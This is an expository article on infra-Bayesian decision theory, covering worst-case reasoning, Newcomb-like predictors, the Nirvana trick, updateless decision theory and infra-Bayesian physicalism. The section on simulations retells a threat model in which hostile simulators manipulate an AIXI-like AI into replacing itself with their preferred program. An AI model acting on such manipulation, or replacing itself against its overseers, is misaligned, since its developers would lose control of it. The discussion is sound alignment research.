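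Kosoy replied that the same complaint applies to Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so one can always ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's. She also argued from learning theory that an algorithm designed to meet a regret bound should stay consistent with the prior, because the bound measures how well a policy does according to that prior. She allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that learns from its own computations and whose earlier self has reason to trust its later self's reasoning more. Another commenter suggested that agents with limited computing power might do better with a looser requirement, because full consistency is demanding. Kosoy saw no need to relax a condition that the formalism already satisfies, though she expected that practical algorithms might use simplified updates.

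Her argument is persuasive for someone designing a learning algorithm, who has to evaluate the whole algorithm in advance. It does not show that a person who ignores the lost branch is making a mistake. That depends on whether that person has any reason to care how the plan would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

### The objection to worst-case reasoning

The maximin rule drew more criticism than the update. One commenter wrote that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that he did not choose his policies with that in mind. Another predicted that an agent that understood most of physics but not some particle would treat the particle as an enemy. If data from an experiment on the particle then passed through a badly secured computer, the agent might blow up the laboratory because it would assume that a hostile superintelligence was now running on that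 computer.

Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent applies the maximin rule within each hypothesis, not overall. It has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of these can cap the probability of a stroke. If that cap holds, the agent can learn this and plan accordingly. Similarly, it does not begin with complete uncertainty about every particle and wait for proof that each is harmless. On her account, the agent assumes the worst only about things it does not know and could not learn.

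The arithmetic of mixtures supports this. Suppose an agent can either work or say goodbye to its loved ones. In a normal world, work is worth 1 and goodbyes 0.2. If a meteor is about to strike, work is worth 0 and goodbyes 0.1. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor assigns no weights to the two worlds and compares worst cases, which are 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, so it chooses goodbyes. If it instead gives the normal world a weight of 0.95 and the meteor 0.05, work is worth 0.95 and goodbyes 0.195, so it works. A hypothesis on which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. Diffractor conceded in the discussion that the objection is correct for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, and relied on the prior to avoid that situation.

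So the reply works for agents with a suitable prior, but it leaves open which priors are suitable. A commenter worried that the agent might burn up resources to keep a hypothetical enemy from using them. Diffractor found that the agent acts normally if the weight of the normal hypothesis, multiplied by what burning resources would lose under it, is greater than the weight of the hostile hypothesis, multiplied by what burning them would gain. An agent with strange enough weights would do strange things. As Diffractor noted, the same is true of AIXI. It is also true of any Bayesian agent, so the problem isn't specific to infra-Bayesianism. But the maximin rule was supposed to settle how seriously to take bad possibilities without using probabilities, and that now depends on the choice of prior.

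Another criticism is that the rule is arbitrary. One commenter saw nothing in the mathematics that required the worst case, and suspected that assuming the best case would produce much the same results with suitable adjustments. Kosoy answered that only the worst case gives guarantees. If the agent can learn a class of hypotheses and the true environment satisfies one of them, then a sufficiently patient agent earns, in the limit, at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can express almost any guarantee one might want, which would make the rule far less restrictive than it looks. She said that a well-known alternative, choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, reduces to the maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's reward function.

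These guarantees matter only if the agent can learn its hypotheses, and some hypotheses leave Murphy too much freedom for that. Suppose an agent bets on coin flips. If Murphy chooses the coin's bias once, at the start, the agent can discover it by counting the results and do well from then on. But if Murphy can choose a new bias before every flip, past flips don't predict later ones, and no policy helps. The question of which hypotheses an agent can learn was still largely open in 2020, and proofs of how fast it can learn them came only from 2024 onwards.

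## Predictors and Newcomb's problem, 2020–2023

Diffractor and Kosoy wanted their agent to be able to learn that something in its environment predicts what it will do. Kosoy told Filan that she regards predictors as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent cannot predict whatever is predicting it.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision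 theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends one-boxing, which has the higher expected reward if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The story is artificial, but similar situations can arise elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects such problems to the fact that when an agent is part of the world, other reasoners can think about it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which to expect and treat it the same on both kinds of day, so the results may well favor careful driving. But once many cars drive carefully and people know that they are timid, other drivers start to cut them off. The outcome then depends on the car's policy as well as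 its action on a given day.

### Why an ordinary learner takes both boxes

Bell and colleagues showed that a common kind of learner does not discover that one-boxing pays, even after many rounds of Newcomb's game, if the predictor knows the learner's policy but not its action in the current round. This learner estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others.

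Suppose its current policy is to one-box with probability *p*, and the predictor therefore fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The average rewards are:

- one-boxing: $1,000,000 × *p*
- two-boxing: $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000

Two-boxing looks better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the learner shifts towards it. As *p* falls, the opaque box is full less often, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round. The policy's average reward is $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest, at $1,000,000, when the learner always one-boxes.

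Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result, using smaller rewards in their own example. If the learner keeps exploring, if its estimates become accurate, and if it comes to take the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In some environments, the learner never settles. In one of their examples, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in. The best policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability. A learner that always gives most of the probability to its current favorite cannot do this, so its favorite keeps changing.

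These results depend on what the predictor knows. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The box is usually full when the agent one-boxes, so a standard learner finds the right answer. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code knows the probabilities it uses. The results also depend on the learner scoring single actions. Earlier researchers had studied learners that score whole policies, and these usually converge on the best policy among those they consider.

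### The Nirvana trick

A standard environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy, so no single environment can describe a predictor of the policy. The maximin rule alone doesn't solve this problem. If the agent's credal set contains one environment in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes.

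*Belief functions and decision theory*, one of the 2020 articles, solves this with a device called Nirvana. The set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever deviates from the policy expected in an environment, the history ends there with infinite reward. The following table shows the result for Newcomb's problem.

| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
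|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy selects the worst case, and so never picks an environment that leads to infinite reward. This leaves only the cases in which the prediction is correct, so the agent one-boxes. A credal set must also contain mixtures of the two environments, but these don't change the result, because any chance of infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite.

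The agent does not pursue the infinite reward, because for every policy the set must contain some environment in which that policy never reaches Nirvana. The agent's worst-case expected reward is therefore always finite. Without this condition, an agent might neglect everything else to pursue a reward it never receives.

The article also describes a milder version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version is mathematically neater and fits learning theory better, but it only works if the agent has a reasonable chance of contradicting the prediction reasonably soon. Otherwise, Murphy may lower the agent's expected reward more by mispredicting the agent than the small or distant chance of Nirvana raises it.

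### The link to updateless decision theory

An agent using updateless decision theory chooses a policy before it observes anything. It picks the policy with the best expected result, taking into account that predictors respond to the policy, and then follows it whatever it observes, even if another action later looks better.

Kosoy gave Filan an example called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads has nothing to gain by paying, and it would refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent choosing its policy before the toss would choose to pay, since that policy yields an average of $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100).

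The Nirvana trick gives the same answer. If the agent's policy is to pay and the predictor expects it to refuse, the agent contradicts the prediction whenever the coin lands heads, so Murphy has to use the environment in which the predictor expects payment. If the policy is to refuse, Murphy has to use the environment in which the predictor expects refusal. The worst-case expected payoffs are $499,950 for paying and nothing for refusing. The agent still pays once it has seen heads, because the infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the tails branch and so preserves the ranking of the agent's plans.

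The founders' overview of their sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents the framework as one that "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT" (updateless decision theory). The supporting theorem, in *Belief functions and decision theory*, shows that any set of environments can be translated into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, including environments that depend on the agent's policy through an accurate or unreliable predictor. The agent's best policy under that hypothesis is the one with the highest worst-case reward over the set. If the set contains only one environment, this is the policy that updateless decision theory recommends.

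The theorem requires that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. A repeated Newcomb game meets this condition if the predictor fills the box when the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not if the agent must one-box forever. The article also leaves out the absent-minded driver problem, in which the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, because the framework assumes that agents remember their history.

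Kosoy told Filan that nobody had given updateless decision theory a formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The theorem only partly supports this, because it starts from a complete description of how the environment depends on the policy. It does not tell the agent how to arrive at that description, for instance how to work out whether a near-copy of itself will choose as it does. The article's author calls its survey of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, and found it much more interesting to ask whether an agent that starts with a broad prior could learn that hypothesis by facing the same problem repeatedly.

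### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

The Nirvana trick relies on the agent having a chance to prove a false prediction wrong. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing, it may never get that chance. Box A holds $1, and the predictor puts $100 in box B if it expects the agent to take only B on seeing it full. The agent's policy has to specify what it does if B is full and if B is empty, which makes four possible policies. The predictor may expect any of them, but expecting either of the two in which the agent takes only B when it is full leads to the same payoffs, so the table combines them.

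| Agent's policy | Predictor expects: only B if full | Predictor expects: both if full, only B if empty | Predictor expects: both in either case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B in either case | $100 | $0 | Infinite | $0 |
| Only B if full, both if empty | $100 | Infinite | $1 | $1 |
| Both if full, only B if empty | Infinite | $0 | Infinite | $0 |
| Both in either case | Infinite | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

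The best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. A perfect predictor would fill the box for an agent with this policy, and the agent would get $100. But in the table, this policy ties with always taking both boxes, so the maximin rule does not favor it. Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes in either case. Box B is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted and gets $1. The predictor was wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it cannot reach Nirvana.

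A problem is pseudocausal if, roughly, what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero does not affect its reward. Formally, suppose that a distribution over histories is possible when the agent follows one policy, and that every history with positive probability is also consistent with a second policy. Then the same distribution must be possible when the agent follows the second policy. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes is certain to find box B empty, take both and receive $1. That history is also consistent with the policy of taking only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, but it could not occur under that policy because a perfect predictor would fill B.

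A problem with a perfect predictor can still be pseudocausal. The original Newcomb problem and counterfactual mugging are examples, because the agent faces the predicted decision in the first and has an even chance of facing it in the second. According to *Belief functions and decision theory*, perfect predictors are also harmless when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation. They cause trouble when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent has to leave $1 behind when it sees the full box, and a false prediction keeps the full box from ever appearing.

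A little randomness repairs the method. Suppose the predictor fills or empties box B wrongly 1% of the time. The agent now has some chance of seeing B full and some chance of seeing it empty, whatever the predictor expects. Any difference between its policy and the prediction therefore has at least a 1% chance of leading to Nirvana, which makes the expected reward infinite. Murphy has to predict the policy correctly in every case, and the values become:

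- only B if full, both if empty: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01
- only B in either case: 0.99 × $100 = $99
- both in either case: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2
- both if full, only B if empty: 0.01 × $101 = $1.01

The agent chooses the first policy, as updateless decision theory recommends. The repair depends on the large reward for a contradiction. If that reward were $101, the most anyone can win in this game, Murphy could again expect the agent to take both boxes in either case. An agent with the best policy would then get $1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and $101 in the other, an average of $2, and the two policies would tie again.

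The randomness can also come from the agent. In this version, the agent forms an intention, and a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. The predictor foresees the coin's result and reverses its treatment of the box in those rounds, so the agent sometimes faces a box that it would otherwise never see. The agent reaches Nirvana if its intention differs from the predicted one. The 2020 article also describes a solution without actual randomness, in which an environment may give Nirvana an infinitesimal probability, larger than zero but smaller than any positive real number. With that extension, sets of environments can represent even problems that are not pseudocausal.

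### Whether the trick explains anything

In the comments on a critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, a reader questioned whether the framework had contributed anything to solving Newcomb's problem. Somebody assigns infinite reward to certain cases by hand, and the maximin rule then ignores them. The reader asked why one should not simply cross those cases out. The infinite reward would have been enlightening if it had followed from the theory, the reader argued, but "we just got out what we put in". The reader considered the transparent version of the problem more than an exotic exception, because it showed that the trick enforces consistency between prediction and action only where somebody has built that consistency in.

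Other exchanges support the complaint as far as the original problem goes. A reader of an introductory account observed that the procedure seemed equivalent to evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. The account's author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. Worst-case reasoning is also not essential to one-boxing. Kosoy confirmed to a commenter that the agent still one-boxes if it assumes the best case and contradictions carry an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward.

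Her first reply to the objection was that later formulations drop the trick. They allow environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1, so that a contradiction has no continuation instead of leading to an infinite reward. This removes the strangest feature of the method, but somebody still has to specify that contradictions have no continuation. *Belief functions and decision theory* had already proved the two descriptions equivalent. A pseudocausal hypothesis can be turned into a set of ordinary environments by adding Nirvana, and turned back by deleting every case in which Nirvana has a positive probability. The framework therefore already allows the problem to be written as the reader proposed, by crossing out the impossible cases. The infinite reward is a way of marking those cases, and it does not explain why one-boxing is rational.

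Kosoy considered this a detail. Her main reply was that the objection applies the wrong test. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, which she thinks makes them too simple to be useful standards. She thinks the right test is whether a learning agent converges on the best reward when it plays such games repeatedly. A classical reinforcement learner doesn't in general, though she noted that it does in the original Newcomb problem. She argued that an infra-Bayesian learner provably does as long as the game is pseudocausal.

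This reply is stronger because crossing out cells in a table does not settle how an agent should behave when it is unsure whether it faces a predictor. An infra-Bayesian agent can include that possibility among its hypotheses. The 2020 article extends the theorem about Bayes-optimal policies to infra-Bayesian ones, so if the predictor hypothesis is true, a patient agent that can learn its hypotheses will eventually earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees.

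But the theorem applies only to learnable hypotheses in the prior. Part of the objection therefore still holds, because the agent's designer has to choose a prior that includes predictors. The objection would be weaker with a broad prior than with one built for Newcomb's problem.

Convergence is not unique to infra-Bayesianism, either. An agent can converge by treating each whole policy as an option, trying them all and keeping the one that performs best. Kosoy acknowledged that a known bandit algorithm would do this, but called it blind trial and error that misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world. A proof that an agent can learn efficiently across a wide range of such problems would distinguish her approach. In 2023 she could point to algorithms with reasonably good guarantees for some classes of hypotheses, but nobody had yet proposed one for the class needed to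 model counterfactual mugging. Aryal and colleagues did not test an implemented agent on a simulated Newcomb problem until 2026.

Kosoy's third reply concerned the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. She leaned towards the view that an agent should not be expected to succeed there if the predictor is perfect. To succeed, the agent would have to stick to its policy even after an observation that its hypothesis ruled out completely, which she called being "too updateless". When a learning agent sees something that is impossible under a hypothesis, it must discard that hypothesis and act on the others.

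Kosoy put this in terms of fairness. A decision problem can reward any behavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed some of the ideas behind updateless decision theory, gave the example of an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. Some problems would reward this agent, but nobody concludes that it is irrational to choose differently. A theory of rational choice therefore needs a criterion for which problems count, and Kosoy proposed to make pseudocausality part of it, because agents cannot learn without it. The reader was not persuaded and expected learning agents to master problems that violate pseudocausality despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably existed, but she did not offer one.

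Her argument gives a reason for the restriction that does not depend on the Nirvana trick, which makes the failure look less like an accident of the method. The argument is less convincing for an agent that doesn't need to learn. If such an agent knows for certain that the predictor is perfect and can settle on a policy in advance, it does better by resolving to leave the $1 behind. This may matter little in practice, since no real predictor is perfect and an error rate of 1% is enough to restore the right choice. A learner might still need a long time to benefit from rarer errors. If the predictor errs once in 1,000 rounds, an agent that always takes both boxes will see a full box only about that often.

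Kosoy later qualified her position in the same discussion. She wrote that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for the physicalist version of the theory, whose agents would take only the full box in a repeated game with transparent boxes.

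## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2021–2025

The agents described so far are not part of the environment they learn about. Kosoy and Diffractor call such agents Cartesian, because of the sharp boundary between agent and environment. In 2021 they published infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe the whole universe, including whatever computer runs the agent. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization.

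### Bridge rules and the agent's point of view

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, favors hypotheses that a short program can compute, much as physicists prefer simple theories. But AIXI's hypotheses have to predict what a particular camera will record, which a theory of quantum fields does not do by itself. Each hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, which specifies where the agent is in the universe and how to translate the physics there into observations. Kosoy and Diffractor think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics, in which case AIXI's preference for short programs would no longer amount to a preference for simple physics.

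In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrated the problem with a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, when a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this because the laws of physics don't single out that camera, so an exception for it would need a long description. But for a Cartesian agent, "all the pixels are black" is one of the simplest conditions to state, so the exception adds only a few bits and the hypothesis keeps a substantial prior probability.

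A Cartesian agent also cannot learn from theories about its own origin. People believe the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they then use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it doesn't find a theory more credible for explaining that existence.

A long bridge rule may do little harm to prediction, since Solomonoff induction learns to predict as well as any thousand-bit hypothesis after roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which is not many. Kosoy and Diffractor reply that length can slow learning much more when an agent has to act. If the agent gets no reward until it enters the right password of *n* binary digits, it may need about 2^*n* attempts, so ten more digits multiply the learning time by about a thousand. The example shows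 that long hypotheses can take a long time to learn, but not that bridge rules do, because a wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, while a wrong bridge rule usually makes bad predictions that the agent can learn from.

### Simulations meant to influence the agent

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same bias. As Kosoy retold his argument to Filan, another universe with simple laws might contain intelligent beings who want to influence ours. If they worked out that people here were building a powerful AI that reasons like AIXI, they could simulate everything the AI observes and write the results somewhere very easy to specify in their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.

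The AI now has two hypotheses that fit its observations equally well. The hypothesis that it is in the ordinary world requires a long bridge rule to pick out its camera, while the hypothesis that it is in the simulation requires a much shorter one. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, the prior favors it by a factor of 2^100. No evidence so far has reduced that factor, so the AI is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

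The simulators can use this certainty at a moment they choose, by making the simulation predict that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they prefer. The prediction is false in our world, but the AI finds this out only after it has replaced itself. Filan pointed out that the threat could also cover any departure from a fixed list of instructions. If the AI believed the threat, it would always follow the list and never discover that the threat was empty.

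The argument works only if the AI has a prior close to Solomonoff's and understands the hypothetical simulators well enough to guess what they want. Christiano himself did not expect anybody to build such an AI. Matolcsi considered the scenario unrealistic in this form, but thought it showed more generally that two equally capable agents could reach different conclusions about simulations because they form hypotheses differently.

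### A record of what the universe has computed

Physicalism removes the bridge rule by describing the universe from the outside and leaving the agent to find itself in it. For this, the agent needs beliefs about mathematics as well as physics. Kosoy and Diffractor write Γ for the set of possible computational universes. Each element of Γ is a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. One list gives 63 as the product of 7 and 9, and another gives 16. The agent cannot run every program, so it does not know which list is right. The lists also give outputs for programs that never halt, which is harmless because no observation could contradict those outputs.

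A second set, Φ, contains the possible histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis can describe them in its own terms, such as atoms or tennis balls. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ that allows Knightian uncertainty about both. Its most important part is the link between the two. For instance, if someone types a program into a computer, the number on the screen should match the program's output.

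The theory then represents what a physical history has computed as a subset of Γ, called α, which contains every list of answers that the history leaves open. If all the lists in α give 63 for 7 × 9, the universe has computed 7 × 9. If they disagree, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. A smaller α means the universe has computed more.

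### The bridge transform in a small case

The bridge transform turns a belief about Γ and Φ into a belief about which computations run. Kosoy explained informally to Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output.

Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, so that Γ has two elements. The record α can be {0} or {1}, which both mean that the program runs, or {0, 1}, which means that it doesn't. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. Consider three physical arrangements:

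- A screen shows the program's output.
- A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if it is 1.
- A stone lies on the ground, whatever the output.

The transform considers combinations of an output, a record and a physical state, in which the output must belong to the record. It tests each combination by changing the output while keeping the record and physical state fixed. Whenever the new output is also in the record, the original belief must have allowed that output together with that physical state, because if physics leaves an answer open, a different answer should be compatible with the same physics. The test ignores new outputs that fall outside the record.

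Suppose the output is 0 and the screen shows 0. The record {0, 1} fails, because changing the output to 1 would leave the screen showing 0, which the original belief ruled out. The record {0} passes, because an output of 1 falls outside it. The agent can therefore be certain that the program runs. With the stone, the belief allows the stone to lie there with either output, so the record {0, 1} passes and the program may not be running.

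The lamp is an intermediate case. Suppose the output is 0, and let *a* be the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is on, and *b* the probability that it doesn't run and the lamp is off. Under the original belief, *a* is at most 0.9 and *b* at most 0.1. The same probabilities must also satisfy the limits that apply when the output is changed to 1, which are 0.3 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*. So *a* + *b* is at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the program runs with a probability of at least 0.6. Kosoy and Diffractor proved that, in general, this minimum equals the total variation distance between the two physical distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

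In the full definition, the members of a belief are contributions, which resemble probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. A belief that contains a contribution also contains every smaller one. Let Θ be the original belief. A contribution θ over outputs, records and physical states belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to cases in which the true list of answers belongs to the record α.
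2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, the following procedure gives a member of Θ: replace each list *y* with *s*(*y*), delete the cases in which *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then ignore α.

### Why a single probability distribution does not work

A reader asked whether the construction would work with ordinary probability theory. Kosoy answered that the bridge transform then degenerates, and more or less every program counts as running all the time.

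The agent can treat whether the program runs as an open question only if it has Knightian uncertainty about the output. In the stone example, suppose the agent instead gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and consider the possibility that the program doesn't run. The record is then {0, 1} in every case. The test allows any function *s*, including one that changes every output to 1. That function gives output 1 a probability of 1, but the agent's belief gave it only 1/2, so the possibility fails the test. The same calculation rules out any full probability distribution that gives some weight to the program not running. The agent therefore has to conclude that the program runs, even though the stone has nothing to do with the program.

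Assigning definite probabilities to its own policies would also distort a physicalist agent's decisions. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its own program follows that policy. If it had given the policy a probability of 0.001, only 0.001 of the weight would remain. The theory measures outcomes by their loss, and missing weight adds no loss, so the agent's least likely policies would look best. The Nirvana trick uses this effect deliberately, but here it is unwanted. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior avoids the problem, because every policy can keep its full weight.

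### How the agent finds itself and chooses

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers different things its program could do on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, then the universe runs the program with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees one. The agent no longer needs a description of where its camera is.

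Under this method, the number of copies of an agent that see exactly the same things has no meaning. Kosoy defended this to Filan with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies. The answer is less clear if the servers are side by side, and less clear still for a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no principled way to count copies, so in her account a hypothesis specifies only whether, or with what probability, an agent with a given history exists.

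The agent also has to decide which runs of its program count as its own choices. If every run counted, the agent would have to plan for runs that somebody had started with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Diffractor therefore count an action as the agent's own only if the universe has run the program at every earlier step of the history and the program outputs the earlier actions in that history. They add a similar condition that the agent's computer has worked correctly. They called this definition tentative in 2021.

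The restriction makes the agent act differently from an updateless agent in some unusual cases. Kosoy later described a game in which the agent presses one of two buttons and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it had pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes after either button, but a physicalist agent might take both boxes because it does not regard the version that pressed the other button as itself, and so treats that version's behavior as outside its control.

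### Values about computations

A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with an alien goal, wants paperclips to exist whether or not it sees them. A Cartesian agent's reward depends on its actions and observations, so it can't directly express this goal. Changes in the agent's model of the world also cause trouble. For example, an AI that values people and trees might learn from a chemistry book that everything consists of atoms. Its values would then refer to objects that its new model does not contain. A rule for finding people among the atoms would solve this, but it would be another bridge rule, with the same problems as before.

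Kosoy and Diffractor's solution is to make value depend only on computations. An agent's loss is a function *L*(*y*, α), where *y* is the true list of answers and α is the record of what the universe has computed. A selfish agent cares about which inputs its own program receives. A paperclip maximizer starts from a theory of physics in which it can define a paperclip, and wants the universe to compute a history full of paperclips. They suggest that human values could take a similar form, based on an implicit "theory of people" in the brain.

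This commits the agent to computationalism, a strong philosophical view on which a simulation of a thing is worth as much as the thing. Filan asked about two universes, a quantum one containing a simulated classical world and a classical one containing a simulated quantum world. Kosoy confirmed that a physicalist agent could hardly prefer one to the other. She acknowledged that people might object to this, but found it liberating, since the agent doesn't have to worry about whether its world is a simulation.

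Matolcsi was less comfortable with it. The loss depends on which computations run, not on when, so the agent would see nothing wrong with simulating a person's life one moment at a time, on different computers, a thousand years apart, or even with some of the moments out of order. He saw no practical reason for an AI to do this. He worried more that most people reject computationalism, and that building it into an AI powerful enough to take over the world would impose it on them.

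### What had been gained by 2021

Kosoy and Diffractor's 2021 results concern the bridge transform and its relation to the Cartesian theory. They and later supporters also claimed larger benefits for infra-Bayesian physicalism, but they based those claims on informal arguments or on theorems that nobody had yet proved.

| Claimed gain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs no bridge rule | Argued | Hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and the transform locates the agent |
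| The agent learns faster as a result | Hoped for | No regret bound |
| The theory matches the Cartesian one where a boundary exists | Proved | Finite case, for selfish agents in environments that respond only to actions |
| A computation that must run under a coarse description must also run under a finer one | Proved | Finite case |
| Values survive a change of world model | Argued | Holds if everything of value is a computation |
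| Two agents' values have a common domain | Proved | Immediate from the definition of loss |
| Two agents in one universe agree on which computations run | Hoped for | A conjecture |
| The agent resists hostile simulators | Argued | Simulations lose the advantage of a shorter bridge rule |

A physicalist hypothesis needs no bridge rule, but it is not necessarily short. Matolcsi noted that it also has to include beliefs about the outputs of programs and how these relate to physics. Kosoy replied that any agent needs beliefs about computations, so this requirement does not put physicalism at a disadvantage to AIXI.

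The physicalist theory does not match the Cartesian theory in some environments that contain predictors. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never otherwise occurs, the agent counts the simulated experience as its own under the physicalist theory but ignores it under the Cartesian one. Kosoy and Diffractor expected that agents with unselfish values could avoid this difference, but left the proof for later.

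The common domain for values matters to alignment because it defines exactly what it means for an AI and its user to want the same thing. Cartesian agents with different cameras and limbs have rewards defined over different sets of histories, so nobody can compare the rewards directly. Two physicalist agents with the same loss function may still disagree about which computations run. Kosoy told Filan that she expected physicalist agents in the same universe to satisfy a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that people with the same prior cannot knowingly continue to disagree. Such a theorem would also help against simulators, because an AI could not become convinced that it was in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, had no reason to believe it. In 2021 Kosoy and Diffractor claimed only that hostile simulation hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly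 likely.

Kosoy and Diffractor argue that AIXI could not discover physicalism, even though its prior includes every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's own source code, and AIXI, being uncomputable, has no finite source code. Kosoy later qualified this in her interview with Filan, saying that a Cartesian agent that can experiment with a computer might find a short version of its own program there and arrive at physicalism on its own. She thought the theory would still be needed to analyze what such an agent had come to believe.

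### Why the agent cannot want a computation not to run

In the stone example, the program may be running even though nothing depends on it, and this turned out to be the theory's greatest difficulty. The record {0, 1} passes the test, but so does the record {0} when the output is 0, because changing the output to 1 puts the output outside the record.

Any contribution that passes the tests still passes when its records shrink, provided they keep the true list of answers. With smaller records, each test deletes more cases, leaving a smaller contribution that the original belief also contains. If every record shrinks to a single list, the universe runs every computation. The bridge transform can therefore never rule out that every program runs, though it can establish that a particular program does.

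Kosoy and Diffractor accepted this because any description of the world might be a coarse summary of a finer one, which might contain computations that the summary leaves out. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an unknown structure beneath quantum fields that might encode many suffering people. On this view, an agent should never be certain that a program isn't running.

Together with worst-case reasoning, this limits what the agent can want. Suppose a program simulates torture, the agent loses 1 if the program runs, and acting to prevent it adds 0.1 to the agent's loss. If the agent does nothing, its worst-case loss is 1. If it acts, the worst case still includes the program running, so the loss is 1.1, and the agent chooses to do nothing. Suppose instead that the agent loses 1 if a pleasant program does *not* run, and that acting to make sure it runs adds 0.1 to the loss. The agent's worst-case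 loss is then 0.1 if it acts and 1 if it doesn't, so it acts.

Kosoy and Diffractor proved that an agent with any loss function *L* evaluates its beliefs exactly as if it had another one:

*L*′(*y*, α) = the highest value of *L*(*y*, α′) over all records α′ that contain *y* and lie within α

Under *L*′, running an additional computation can never increase the loss, a constraint called the monotonicity principle. A loss function can be written to penalize torture, but the agent will act as if the penalty did not depend on whether the torture happens.

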